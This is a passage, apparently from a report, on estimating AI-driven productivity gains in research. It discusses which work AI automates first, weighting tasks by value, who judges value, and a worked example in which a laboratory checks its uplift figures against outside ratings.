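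A published reply to their essay accepts much of the historical evidence but doubts that AI will follow the same pattern. AI researchers are very well paid, so companies have a strong reason to automate their work first, even if the AI is expensive to run. Few regulations prevent this, and the companies understand this job better than any other. A scientist with 99 bad ideas and one excellent one can also have a fine career, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable, so AI that is brilliant only occasionally may be useful in research before surgery. The reply adds that faster research on chips or weapons could matter greatly to a country's power even if it added little to economic output. Another critic notes that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than the resulting gain in measured productivity.

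Events since then have favoured the reply's view of which work AI would automate first. AI has transformed mathematics and sped up work at AI companies, while most ordinary jobs have changed much less. It is not yet clear whether automating research or ordinary jobs will create more value. The critic's point about cancer also applies to every forecast in this section, because they all measure output, while much of the value of medical research is in longer and healthier lives.

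### What a sound estimate has to report

When a laboratory announces that AI has made its researchers three times as productive, readers need to know whether the figure covers last year's tasks, this year's, or only those for which people used AI. The hours counted should include time spent on checking AI's work and on failed attempts. Ideally, researchers would list their tasks before learning whether they could use AI, as in METR's trials, and the laboratory would also record which tasks they kept off the list.

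The estimate then needs to weight work by its value. Tamkin and McCrory give the example of a programmer who makes ten changes in a day with Claude, nine of them minor updates to documentation and one a critical repair. Counting changes gives the repair no more weight than a minor update. Averaging over people creates the same problem. In a group of 100 researchers, one might produce half of the total value. If AI makes that person's work worth 10% more and doubles the value of everyone else's, the median uplift is a factor of 2, but the group's total value rises by a factor of only 1.55.

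The weights also depend on who judges value. METR's survey defined value as what respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable, which suits an employer but can differ greatly from the value to society. METR suggests asking managers or people who study productivity instead of relying on workers' views of their own output. For research, outside specialists could rate the problems in advance.

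Finally, an estimate should cover how people used the time they saved, including any moves between tasks or fields. If ten teams each become twice as fast and all chase the same result, every team can correctly report an uplift of 2, but society gets only one result, somewhat sooner. This is a practical concern because the range of topics has narrowed among scientists who use AI.

With all three pieces of information, a laboratory can also check its own figures. Suppose its researchers used to spend 60% of their time on experiments, 25% on code and 15% on writing. AI makes code five times as fast and writing three times as fast, which gives an uplift of 1.43 on old tasks. The shares are now 70%, 20% and 10%, which gives an uplift of 2 on new tasks. If outside specialists, who don't know which work involved AI, judge the year's results to be worth only 20% more than before, value has risen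 by less than the supposed minimum of 43%. The researchers may be spending the saved time badly, further results may be worth less than the first ones, or the specialists may have missed something important. Without the ratings, the laboratory could have published either uplift figure without noticing the problem.
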